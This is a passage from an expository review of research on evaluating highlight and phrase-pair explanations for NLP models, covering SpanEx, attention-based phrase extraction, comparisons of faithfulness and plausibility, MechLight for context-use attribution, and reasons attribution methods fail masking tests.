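Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx, a dataset of 7,071 examples, to find out which links people use. 3,865 examples come from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. For each example, three professional annotators saw the correct label, linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other, and classified each relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a more general term). They marked the longest meaningful phrases first, such as "two women" and "two men", and then any shorter ones inside them.

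The guidelines tied these relations to the labels. Every contradiction needed at least one antonym pair, for example, and annotators had to correct examples that broke the rules. SpanEx therefore records how a known label follows from the texts, which may differ from how a reader would first arrive at that label.

The annotators often agreed on a link but not on its exact boundaries. On SNLI, all three marked exactly the same words for only 24% of the longer phrase pairs. The share rises to 65% if one shared word on each side counts as a match.

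Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed the annotated pairs from the inputs of six BERT and RoBERTa models and measured comprehensiveness per removed token. One baseline used two random phrases, and the other combined an annotated phrase with a random phrase from the other text. The table gives the results for longer phrases on SNLI and the relation that should matter most for each label.

| Label | Relation | Annotated pair | One annotated phrase | Two random phrases |
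|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Antonym | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral | Premise more general | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment | Hypothesis more general | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

They conclude that the models rely on links similar to those people use. The contradiction and neutral results support this, but for entailment the annotated pairs did worse than both baselines.

The removal test may be the problem here. Suppose the premise is "All workers joined for a French dinner" and the hypothesis is "All workers joined for a dinner". Removing the dinner from both sentences leaves two matching statements, so the label should stay the same. Removing it from the premise alone leaves a detail in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't support, so the prediction is more likely to change. A model could therefore compare the right phrases and still get a low comprehensiveness score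 for that pair.

### Extracting phrase pairs from a model

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also proposed a way to extract phrase pairs from a model without human annotations:

1. Select one attention head in the model's top layer. An attention head assigns a weight to each pair of tokens and uses these weights to pass information between them.
2. Build a graph in which every token is a node. Keep only the links between the two texts, with the attention weights as their strengths.
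3. Use the Louvain algorithm to divide the tokens into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Join neighbouring tokens of a community into phrases, and pair the phrases from the first text with those from the second. The score of a pair is the sum of its link weights.

The Louvain algorithm searches for a division of tokens into communities that maximises modularity, which compares the links inside each community with those expected by chance. It starts with every token in its own community and moves tokens to neighbouring communities as long as modularity rises. This avoids testing every possible combination of phrases.

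The following invented weights for the e-SNLI pair about the adult with the stick add up to 1. For simplicity, the links have no direction.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "stick" | "empty-handed" | 0.40 |
| "holds" | "empty-handed" | 0.25 |
| "a" | "empty-handed" | 0.05 |
| "adult" | "adult" | 0.20 |
| "adult" | "empty-handed" | 0.10 |

If "holds", "a", "stick" and "empty-handed" form one community, it contains 0.70 of the link weight and 0.75 of the weighted link ends, so its modularity is 0.70 − 0.75² ≈ 0.14. The two "adult" tokens form the other community, with 0.20 − 0.25² ≈ 0.14. The total is about 0.28, while a single community of all the tokens would have 1 − 1² = 0. The division therefore yields the phrase pair "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", with a score of 0.70. If "a" had been placed in another community, the phrase would have split into "holds" and "stick".

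The choice of attention head is a weak point. One of the two selection methods divides the classifier's input vector into equal sections, treats each section as the output of one head, and picks the section that contributes most to the predicted class. But BERT mixes the outputs of its heads before they reach the classifier, so a section does not correspond to a single head.

When the models were given only the top three extracted phrase pairs, they kept much more of their accuracy than with the baseline phrases. The extracted pairs also scored slightly better on sufficiency. But both baselines scored much better on comprehensiveness, so the extracted phrases were often enough for the prediction without being necessary for it.

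Some of the extracted pairs make sense, such as "one tan girl" and "a boy" for a contradiction, but others don't, such as "feeling" and "is". Ray Choudhury and colleagues call that last pair incorrect because the words have no such relation, but this is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness. They also reject "hand" and "together", from "A couple walk hand in hand down a street" and "A couple is walking together", although this looks like part of a sensible pair.

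### A common framework

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) later used these phrase pairs to guide written explanations. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared highlighted words, word pairs and phrase pairs directly. It used three techniques, Shapley values, attention weights and Integrated Gradients, each of which has a version for words and a version for word pairs. The Louvain algorithm turns the word pairs into phrase pairs. The paper tested each technique on two models, BERT and BART (a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder), and two datasets, SNLI and FEVER, which gives 12 comparisons of the three forms.

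A word pair can score high even when the words do not interact. The Shapley version counts a word's contributions only in orders where the other word is already present, and averages the results for the two words. If a model adds 0.5 for one word and 0.3 for the other, the pair scores (0.25 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.20, although neither word affects the other's contribution. A model that adds 0.8 only when both words are present gives the pair a higher score, 0.40.

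The forms also differ in size. The top phrase pair might contain four tokens, while the top word is only one, and removing more tokens usually changes a prediction more. Sun and colleagues therefore use a dynamic threshold. For each input, they count the different tokens in the top phrase pairs and allow the other forms the same number. If the top phrase pair is "two women" and "two men", which has four tokens, the word explanation gets its four highest-scoring words. The word-pair explanation gets enough pairs to reach four different tokens, which could mean three pairs if some share a word.

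They measured four properties:

- **Faithfulness** consists of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but both count changes in the predicted label and ignore smaller changes in probability. The threshold comes from the top three phrase pairs.
- **Human agreement** is the mean average precision against annotated words. For word pairs and phrase pairs, a second version checks whether the explanation links the same items as the annotators did.
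- **Simulatability** is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. A second model of the same architecture takes the place of a person. It learns to reproduce the first model's predictions, once with the important words marked in the input and once without, and the score is the difference in F1.
- **Complexity** is the entropy of the importance scores. If *P*ᵢ is the share of the total importance that belongs to item *i*, complexity is −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ. Four items with equal scores have a complexity of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have 0.94. Lower is better, on the assumption that people understand an explanation more easily if a few items stand out.

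The sufficiency results need some caution because the paper describes the score inconsistently. In its formula, an unchanged prediction scores 1, so higher should be better, but the captions say that lower is better, and the appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes. The formula is probably a mistake, but if the scores did follow it, the ranking on sufficiency would be the reverse of the published one.

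### Results by form

The table shows how many of the 12 comparisons each form won. The first two rows follow the paper's text. The others come from counting the detailed results, which Sun reprints in the thesis.

| Property | Words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Human agreement (words) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
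| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Phrase pairs lead on every measure except comprehensiveness, where they never come first. Sun and colleagues explain that phrases include context words that do not contribute to the prediction. This hurts phrase pairs under the dynamic threshold, because every "two" or "are" in a phrase takes up a token that a word explanation can use for something more important. Phrase pairs still beat random selection on comprehensiveness every time, whereas word pairs mostly failed to do so with Integrated Gradients.

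Their lead on sufficiency is less certain. Single words consistently beat the random baseline, but word pairs and phrase pairs did not do so reliably on FEVER.

The scores for human agreement, in percent, show a similar problem. Each cell lists Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients in that order.

| Setting | Words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs | Random words | Random phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
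| BERT, SNLI | 75.5 / 77.6 / 70.7 | 74.9 / 79.6 / 73.2 | 75.6 / 78.3 / 76.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 58.1 / 56.9 / 61.1 | 66.9 / 67.3 / 70.5 | 67.0 / 68.7 / 72.2 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 65.7 / 73.7 / 70.4 | 84.9 / 75.9 / 86.1 | 80.2 / 76.3 / 82.8 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4 / 52.2 / 57.6 | 67.0 / 63.4 / 71.0 | 68.8 / 65.3 / 70.2 | 60.9 | 69.5 |

On FEVER, random phrase pairs match the human annotations better than any of the word explanations do. Much of the advantage of phrase pairs must therefore come from their form, not from what the techniques found out about the model. The human annotations may also be biased towards phrase pairs, because FEVER has none for single words and Sun and colleagues took the words from the annotated pairs in SpanEx.

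Links are harder to get right than words. With attention weights from BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs scored 78.3% for words but 57.4% for links, and most other scores for links were below 40%. Phrase pairs did better than word pairs on links in all 12 comparisons, but random phrase pairs also did better than random word pairs in every setting.

For simulatability, the figures are gains in F1 points, with the techniques in the same order.

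| Setting | Words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 0.6 / 1.1 | 3.2 / 2.0 / 4.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 3.9 / 2.2 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 3.9 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 5.2 / 5.1 |
| BART, SNLI | 8.3 / 1.5 / 5.9 | 3.6 / 4.3 / 4.7 | 7.9 / 7.4 / 6.6 |
| BART, FEVER | 6.7 / 1.6 / 0.7 | 5.5 / 2.5 / 1.3 | 7.2 / 2.7 / 1.8 |

Phrase pairs win ten comparisons here, although the paper's text reports nine. Highlighting words gives the largest single gain, 8.3 points. When Sun and colleagues appended the explanation to the input instead of marking words inside it, phrase pairs won only eight comparisons.

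An explanation can score well on simulatability without being faithful, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The choice of highlighted words can reveal the predicted class, because the techniques choose words for their effect on that class. Sun and colleagues argue instead that highlights cannot leak the predicted label because they add no information to the input.

Complexity depends more on the technique and model. With BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs scored 1.11 with attention weights and 2.10 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 2.19 for random scores. With BART on SNLI, attention scored higher than Integrated Gradients, at 1.93 versus 1.63. Entropy also does not account for the length of each item, so an explanation dominated by one pair of ten-word phrases counts as simple. Sun and colleagues did not test whether people find such explanations simple.

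### Comprehensiveness against human agreement

Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement, and suggest that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible. Their evidence is that phrase pairs have higher human agreement than words but are less comprehensive. They add that Shapley values do well on comprehensiveness but have the lowest agreement on links.

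The second observation holds for BERT but not generally for BART, where Shapley values gave phrase pairs their best agreement on links on FEVER. Attention weights are a counterexample, because they were among the better techniques for comprehensiveness and also gave phrase pairs their highest agreement on links in three of the four settings. Word pairs don't fit well either, since they scored best in five comparisons on comprehensiveness and agreed with people better than single words did in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the 2020 comparison, the most faithful methods for BERT on e-SNLI also agreed best with people.

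These are comparisons of averages. They cannot show whether, for a given input, a more comprehensive explanation tends to agree less with the annotators.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to predict a label, copy the words in the input that served as evidence, and write an explanation. The inputs were Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali translations of e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. The models always copied the evidence in the input's language, but wrote their explanations in either that language or English.

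Two models, four languages and three datasets gave 24 comparisons. In all of them, asking for English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency, while accuracy changed by at most 0.01. For Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461, sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387 (higher is better here), and human agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.467.

Human agreement rose in six of eight comparisons on e-SNLI, six of eight on FEVER and four of eight on HateXplain. Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how often each combination occurred for individual inputs with Qwen.

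| Change with English explanations | e-SNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement up, comprehensiveness down | 41% | 18% |
| Both down | 22% | 51% |
| Agreement down, comprehensiveness up | 12% | 9% |
| Both up | 7% | 4% |
| Mixed or no change | 18% | 18% |

The trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people is common on e-SNLI, but on HateXplain both usually get worse together. In one Chinese example, the model's Chinese explanation cited a slur, but its English explanation cited only the general hostility around it. The English explanation therefore left out a word that mattered to both the annotators and the prediction.

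Banerjee and colleagues interpret lower comprehensiveness together with higher sufficiency as a sign that the model is rationalising its prediction after the fact. But Sun and colleagues' phrase pairs also have lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency than single words, and they come from attribution techniques rather than a model's own justifications, so extra context words in the phrases are enough to produce this combination.

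The English instruction could also affect the predictions themselves. If it made a model less likely to change its label no matter which words were removed, comprehensiveness would fall because removing the evidence would change fewer predictions, and sufficiency would rise because keeping only the evidence would preserve more of them. This could happen even if the choice of evidence were no less faithful. Masking the same number of random words under both instructions would show how much of the shift comes from this effect.

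## Testing highlights against a known source of the answer

Masking tests have no independent record of which words a model used. Planted shortcuts provide one, but only for models trained on artificial tokens. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar record for existing language models by supplying texts that contradicted what the models had memorised. They could then tell from each answer whether the model had used the text or its memory.

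The question matters for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and adds them to a model's input. The model can then answer from those documents or from its parametric knowledge, which it memorised in training. Users who see only the answer often cannot tell which source the model used.

### Four scenarios

Suppose a model answers "Havana" when asked for the capital of Cuba, and is then asked again with the sentence "The capital of Cuba is Accra" added to the question. If it now answers "Accra", the answer came from the added sentence, and a good highlight explanation should point to that sentence. If it still answers "Havana", the answer came from memory.

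| Scenario | Supplied text | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | "The capital of Cuba is Accra." | Accra (text), Havana (memory) |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Peru is Tunis." | Tunis (text), Havana (memory) |
| Double-Conflicting | "The capital of Cuba is Accra." "The capital of Cuba is Oslo." | Accra (first passage), Oslo (second passage) |
| Mixed | "The capital of Peru is Tunis." "The capital of Cuba is Accra." | Tunis (first passage), Accra (second passage) |

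For the two scenarios with two passages, Sun and colleagues compare only examples in which the model followed one of the passages. They also repeat these scenarios with the passages in reverse order.

They adapted four existing datasets. For each model, they first asked every question without any text and kept only the examples whose conflicting text contradicted the model's own answer.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Average length of a conflicting text |
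|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | Capitals of countries | 55,830 | 37.9 |
| CounterFact | Short facts about people and places | 802 | 44.8 |
| Fakepedia | Invented encyclopaedia passages | 5,348 | 704.5 |
| ConflictQA | Questions from several domains | 1,343 | 593.1 |

The lengths are presumably in characters, since "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta." has 39. The "long" texts would then be paragraphs of little more than 100 words. To limit computation, Sun and colleagues used at most 2,000 examples per scenario from each of the two short datasets and 1,000 from each of the others.

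The five models were GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Three of the four explanation methods were established: Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the weights of one attention head in the last layer, and Feature Ablation, which is Occlusion under another name, here with a padding token as the replacement. The fourth, MechLight, was new.

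### Three measures

**Document-level attribution accuracy** measures whether a highlight points to the text that the model used. With one passage, Sun and colleagues compare examples answered from memory with examples answered from the text. They take the five highest-scoring tokens and calculate the average rank of the passage's tokens among them:

margin = average rank in memory examples − average rank in text examples

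Rank 1 is the highest, so a positive margin means the passage ranked higher when the model used it. If its average rank is 3.2 when the model doesn't use it and 2.5 when it does, the margin is 0.7. With two passages, a margin is also calculated within each example, by subtracting the used passage's average rank from the unused passage's.

Averaging ranks can give odd results. If all five top tokens come from the passage, their average rank is 3, but if only the top-ranked token does, the average is 1. Taken literally, the formula gives the better average to the highlight with four of its five tokens outside the passage.

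**Simulatability** measures how well the scores of the top five context tokens predict which source the model used. Sun and colleagues estimate it in two ways, one of which is the share of uncertainty about the source that the scores remove. If half the answers come from each source, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and scores that reduce it to 0.8 bits remove 20%.

They estimate the remaining uncertainty from the five examples with the most similar scores. If the model used the text in four of the five, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. With so few examples, useless scores can look informative. If the sources are evenly split and the scores are random, the five examples will divide 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time. Over all possible splits, the estimate averages about 0.83 bits when the true value is 1 bit, so random scores appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty.

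The other estimate largely avoids this problem. A small neural network predicts the source for each new batch of examples before it learns the correct sources. Each prediction scores −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct source. A probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.9 gives 0.15 bits, so a lower average is better.

**Token-level attribution accuracy** measures whether a method finds the exact word that the model copied. If the copied word is "Accra" and it has the fourth-highest score, its reciprocal rank is 1/4. The average over all examples is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the copied word always ranks first.

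This measure uses only examples in which the model answered from the text. A rule that highlighted every city name in the supplied text would therefore score perfectly on World Capital with one passage, without using any information about the model.

### From an attention head to word scores

Each attention head in a Transformer adds a vector to a running total, from which the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. MechLight estimates how much each head contributed to the answer and then looks at where the most relevant head collected its information:

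1. At the point where the model generates its answer, take the vector *r* that each head adds to the running total.
2. Calculate the head's direct contribution to the logit of each competing answer. For an answer *a*, this is *W*ₐ · *r*, where *W*ₐ is the list of weights that the model uses to score *a*.
3. Subtract the contribution to the competing answer from the contribution to the answer the model gave.
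4. Select the head with the largest difference, from any layer.
5. Use this head's attention weights on the input tokens as the word scores.

The following contributions are invented.

| Head | To "Accra" | To "Havana" | "Accra" minus "Havana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.6 |

Head B contributes most to "Accra" but contributes almost as much to "Havana", so it hardly affects the choice between them. MechLight selects head A if the model answers "Accra" and head C if it answers "Havana". If head A is selected and puts a weight of 0.60 on "Accra" and 0.15 on "Cuba", these weights become the words' scores.

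The established attention method also uses a single head, but it searches only the last layer and ignores the competing answer. Its much weaker results suggest that the choice of head matters more than the use of attention weights.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that MechLight has limits. Later layers can cancel a head's contribution, the answer may depend on several heads, and a head can attend to a word that doesn't cause the answer.

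### Results by method

The table gives the main results for the Conflicting scenario, along with simulatability for two passages. Most of the figures for one passage are medians over models and datasets, but the MRR for attention is a mean.

| Measure | Feature Ablation | Integrated Gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed, Conflicting | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% | 16.5% |
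| Uncertainty removed, two passages | 17.9% | low | low | 24.9% |
| MRR, Conflicting | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 | 0.345 |

MechLight had more positive results than any other method on the document-level margins for one passage. Feature Ablation was often good but varied widely between models and datasets, while Integrated Gradients and attention stayed close to zero. All methods predicted the source better in the Irrelevant scenario than in the Conflicting one. With two passages, MechLight did best on the margins between groups and on simulatability, followed by Feature Ablation. Results for the top three and top nine tokens were consistent with those for the top five.

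The percentages are hard to interpret. If the calculation followed the published description, random scores would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty when the two sources are equally common, and about a third when one source accounts for 90% of the answers. The 9% for Integrated Gradients and attention is below both figures, which suggests that the actual calculation differed from the description. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy because the estimate based on sequential prediction showed similar trends.

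Integrated Gradients did much better at finding the answer word. With two passages, its average MRR was 0.436, compared with 0.526 for MechLight and 0.162 for attention. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Integrated Gradients has no value for making context use transparent. This is too strong, but a method can find the answer word without showing where the answer came from. If it gives "Accra" a high score whether the model answers "Accra" or "Havana", it finds the right word in the first case, but the score does not indicate the answer's source.

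MechLight also had an advantage over the other methods because its choice of head already depends on the source that the highlight is supposed to reveal. It selects a head that favours the text when the model answered from the text, and one that favours memory when the model answered from memory. If Sun and colleagues selected one head for each whole group, which their equations allow, a classifier could predict the source partly from differences between the two heads' typical weights.

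The same requirement limits MechLight in practice. Users have to run the model without the text to get the memorised answer. Comparing the two answers would then show the source without any highlight. Likewise, anyone who knows the competing answers in two passages can see which passage the model followed. The other methods explained only the answer the model gave. The comparison would be fairer if they explained the difference between the logits of the two answers. Even with its advantage, MechLight's results are far from perfect.

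### Position and length

No method ranked the passage the model used higher in every setting. In the longer texts, Feature Ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the second passage, which is closer to the question, even when the answer came from the first. Attention and MechLight tended to favour the first, even when the answer came from the second. The pattern remained after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so it depends on the passages' position, not their content.

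MechLight's good margins between groups partly hide this bias, as the following invented ranks show.

| | Rank of first passage | Rank of second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the first passage | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Model used the second passage | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Each passage ranks half a place higher when the model uses it, so both margins between groups are positive. But the first passage always ranks above the second, so the highlight is misleading whenever the answer comes from the second. The margin within examples is more relevant to users, because they usually see one explanation at a time and can't compare groups.

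Sun and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from the models relying on certain positions or from the explanation methods. Since the methods favoured opposite ends of the same inputs, a preference in the models cannot fully explain both patterns.

Longer texts also made the copied word harder to find. On ConflictQA, all four methods struggled to place it among the top ten tokens, and Feature Ablation usually failed to do so on Fakepedia with two passages. Some of this decline would occur with any method, because a longer text has more words to choose from. A random ranking has an expected MRR of about 0.18 for 20 tokens and 0.04 for 150. Sun and colleagues compare the methods only with each other, so it is unclear how much worse they become relative to chance.

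To see what the methods highlighted instead, Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset. In these examples, the model had copied its answer from a conflicting text, but the answer was missing from the top five tokens. They found three common patterns:

- About a third of failures on the short datasets highlighted punctuation or common words such as "The".
- About half of those on ConflictQA and a third on Fakepedia highlighted words close to the answer. In "Veteran producer and studio head Dore Schary", for example, the highlight covered the description but missed the name.
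- About half of those on World Capital and ConflictQA, and a quarter on the other two datasets, highlighted words in the question.

An explanation can be right to highlight words from the question. A model needs "capital" and "Cuba" to find the answer, and replacing either could change its answer. An explanation that ranks "Accra" below both gets a low reciprocal rank but could still accurately describe what influenced the answer. An explanation that omits "Accra" is harder to defend.

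### Masking scores and the source of the answer

Sun and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two models on two datasets. The comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, were:

| Setting | Feature Ablation | Integrated Gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital, Qwen2.5-7B, Conflicting | 122.7 | 118.0 | 127.9 | 119.3 |
| World Capital, Qwen2.5-7B, Double-Conflicting | 182.7 | 180.7 | 184.4 | 177.3 |
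| World Capital, Pythia-6.9B, Conflicting | 113.6 | 114.5 | 96.4 | 104.2 |
| World Capital, Pythia-6.9B, Double-Conflicting | 187.7 | 186.7 | 155.4 | 174.8 |
| Fakepedia, Qwen2.5-7B, Conflicting | 843.7 | 834.6 | 849.1 | 819.0 |
| Fakepedia, Qwen2.5-7B, Double-Conflicting | 1690.2 | 1688.5 | 1645.8 | 1621.8 |
| Fakepedia, Pythia-6.9B, Conflicting | 815.6 | 811.1 | 614.1 | 691.1 |
| Fakepedia, Pythia-6.9B, Double-Conflicting | 1683.5 | 1685.4 | 817.8 | 1023.4 |

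The formula measures changes in log probability, but a change of 122.7 would mean the answer became about 10⁵³ times less likely. The published values are therefore probably on another scale, although one can still compare the methods within each row.

MechLight, the best method for identifying the source, comes third or last in every row. Integrated Gradients is always within 4% of Feature Ablation, although Feature Ablation was much better at identifying the source. MechLight does better on sufficiency, with the best score in four of the eight settings, compared with three for Feature Ablation and one for Integrated Gradients.

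The paper interprets these results in two incompatible ways. It first calls the poor performance of Integrated Gradients and attention surprising because both score high on faithfulness. Later, it treats the success of Feature Ablation and MechLight as evidence that faithfulness and usefulness are linked. In the thesis, Sun summarises the study as showing that highlights can score high on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of context use.

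Comprehensiveness supports that summary only if a high score indicates faithfulness, and the scores here barely differ between methods. On World Capital, the test masks up to five of only about twenty input tokens, so masking almost any five might damage the answer. The table also lacks a random baseline. Integrated Gradients may therefore seem faithful only because the masking test is too weak to expose its faults.

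The tests also measure different things. Masking shows whether the answer depends on certain words, which can include words in the question. The source test shows whether the explanation changes in the right way when the model switches from using the text to using its memory. An explanation that gave the same words high scores in both cases could pass the masking test, but it would miss the most important difference between the two answers, which is their source.

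### Whether the answer settles the source

If a model were given the sentence "The capital of Cuba is Havana" and answered "Havana", the answer would not show whether it had used the sentence or its memory. Sun and colleagues exclude such examples and acknowledge that there is no gold standard for them. This seriously limits what the results cover, because accurate documents about well-known facts will often agree with what a model has memorised.

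Replacing "Havana" with "Accra" and checking whether the model follows the text does not reliably show where its original answer came from. The change introduces a conflict between the text and the model's memory, so a model that copies "Accra" may still have relied on memory for "Havana".

Even when the text and the model's memory disagree, some answers are better evidence than others of which source the model used. The answer "Accra" must depend on the sentence, because the model gave a different answer without it. The answer "Havana" shows that the model answered from memory, but not that the sentence had no effect. The contradiction may have made the model less certain. A faithful explanation could then include "Accra" as evidence against the answer. Signed methods can give the word a negative score, but attention weights cannot be negative.

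Answers can also combine several sources. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, answering where the film's director was born requires both. Sun and colleagues restrict the framework to answers with one dominant source and suggest that future versions could accept a set of correct passages. They also limit it to short answers, because a long answer may draw on different passages in different sentences.

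The conflicts are artificial. They use plainly false claims such as "The capital of Cuba is Accra", whereas in practice a retrieved document may correct something the model learned years ago. Models may process a believable update differently from an absurd claim. *CUB*, by Hagström, Kim and colleagues, describes the more practical problem of models that ignore relevant information because it contradicts outdated memory. Its benchmark covers several kinds of noisy context, but it tests techniques for changing how models use context, not explanations of that use.

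The models in the study are also small by 2026 standards, and Sun and colleagues say that instruction-tuned and much larger models remain to be studied. A larger model may use more heads for the same task, which would make a method based on a single head less complete.

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* describes an approach that needs no false statements, so it also works on ordinary text. It identifies words in a translation that depend on the context and links them to the parts of the context that led the model to choose them. The evaluation compares these links with human annotations, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

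## Why attribution methods fail the tests

The highlights that Sun and colleagues tested often missed the source of an answer, and several methods in the 2020 comparison did no better than random rankings. A poor score may mean that the method missed words that influenced the output, or that something else about the test lowered the score. Some causes are already clear. Averaged gradients can cancel out, which is a fault in the method, while unfamiliar masked inputs and the model-specific limits of AOPC are faults in the test. Position bias may come from the method or the model, and there are at least four other possible causes.

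| Cause | Where it lies | What researchers have shown | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant words | Method | Occlusion and gradients can give important words a score of zero | How often this happens in trained text classifiers |
| Different ways of removing words | Between method and test | The 2020 study used a zero value for Occlusion and mask tokens for the test | How much this worsened Occlusion's score |
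| Compensation by attention | Method | A proof, and measurements inside language models | That correcting it makes explanations more faithful |
| Insensitivity to the model's weights | Method | Some saliency maps for images barely depend on the weights | Whether the same is true of methods for text |

### Redundant words

Occlusion can miss redundant words, as in the film review that contained both "boring" and "dull". The simplest model with such redundancy is *f* = *x*₁ OR *x*₂, which outputs 1 if at least one of two words is present. When both are present, Occlusion gives each word a score of 0, although removing both would lower the output to 0. Shapley values give each word 0.5.

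The zeros correctly describe the effect of removing one word, but they are misleading about which words are behind the prediction. Suppose a model rates how negative a film review is by the formula 0.9 × ("boring" OR "dull") + 0.1 × "long". With all three words present, the output is 1. The table shows what happens when a masking test removes the words in order of their scores.

| Method | Scores: "boring", "dull", "long" | Order of removal | Total loss after each step | AOPC |
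|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.1 | "long", "boring", "dull" | 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | "boring", "dull", "long" | 0.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.63 |

Occlusion ranks the least important word first, and its AOPC is close to the worst possible value for this model, 0.37. Here the test correctly exposes a fault in the method. But the result depends on how many words the test removes. If it stops after one word, removing the word Occlusion ranks first lowers the output by 0.1, while removing the word ranked first by Shapley values leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion then gets the better score, even though its explanation is worse.

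### Occlusion in the 2020 study

Occlusion replaced one word at a time with the value zero, whereas the masking test of Atanasova and colleagues replaced up to all of the words with a mask token. Atanasova and colleagues do not specify whether zero means an embedding of zeros or token number zero, which is the padding token in BERT's standard vocabulary. Either would give the model a different input from the mask token.

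Shapley Value Sampling measures each word's contribution with many different sets of other words missing, so it should have done much better than Occlusion if removing single words were the main problem. Its faithfulness score was better in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Occlusion's was better in the other four, one of which involves the Shapley score that may be a copying error. Both methods did much worse than the L2 variants of the gradient-based methods in all nine. Redundancy therefore seems to explain little of the gap between Occlusion and the L2 variants, unless the study sampled too few orders for the Shapley scores to be accurate.

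The replacement value could matter more. Hase and colleagues found that zero embeddings can reduce BERT's accuracy much more than mask tokens do. A word's score can therefore reflect how zeros affect the model, which is irrelevant when the test inserts mask tokens. If Shapley Value Sampling also used zeros, this would help explain why both methods did badly. But a difference in accuracy does not show how much the ranking of words would change. The best methods in the study also discarded the signs of their scores, so the replacement value is not the only difference between them and Occlusion.

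One could distinguish between these explanations by computing Occlusion scores with zeros and with mask tokens, then running the masking test on both sets of scores with each replacement. If the mismatch is the cause, Occlusion should do clearly better when the two replacements match. Edin and colleagues used mask tokens for both Occlusion and AOPC in their work on normalisation, but they did not test mismatched replacements for comparison.

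Using the same replacements to compute the scores and to run the test gives a method an advantage over methods that use different ones, as LIME may have had in ERASER. If the model reacts strangely to mask tokens, the scores and the test will be distorted in the same way, and a good result will not reveal the distortion.

### Saturated gradients

Gradients can miss redundant words for the same reason Occlusion does. A continuous version of the OR model is *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), whose output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs or taking their L2 norm still gives zero.

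Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both slopes are 1 for the first half, until the inputs sum to 1, and zero for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so each input gets a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

A confident prediction alone does not cause this problem. If a two-class classifier turns its total evidence into a probability *p* with the usual S-shaped function, its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. This slope scales every word's gradient equally, so the ranking of the words stays the same. The ranking changes only if saturation inside the network affects some words more than others, as in the film review, where "boring" and "dull" have gradients of zero and "long" has 0.1.

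It is unclear how often this happens in practice. There is no sign in the 2020 results that it was a serious problem for gradients with the L2 norm, since that method had the best faithfulness scores on short texts.

### Compensation by attention

Attention can produce a similar effect inside a Transformer. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens and proposed a correction. Three of the seven authors, Joakim Edin, Tuukka Ruotsalo and Maria Maistro, list the University of Copenhagen as an affiliation and also worked on normalised AOPC.

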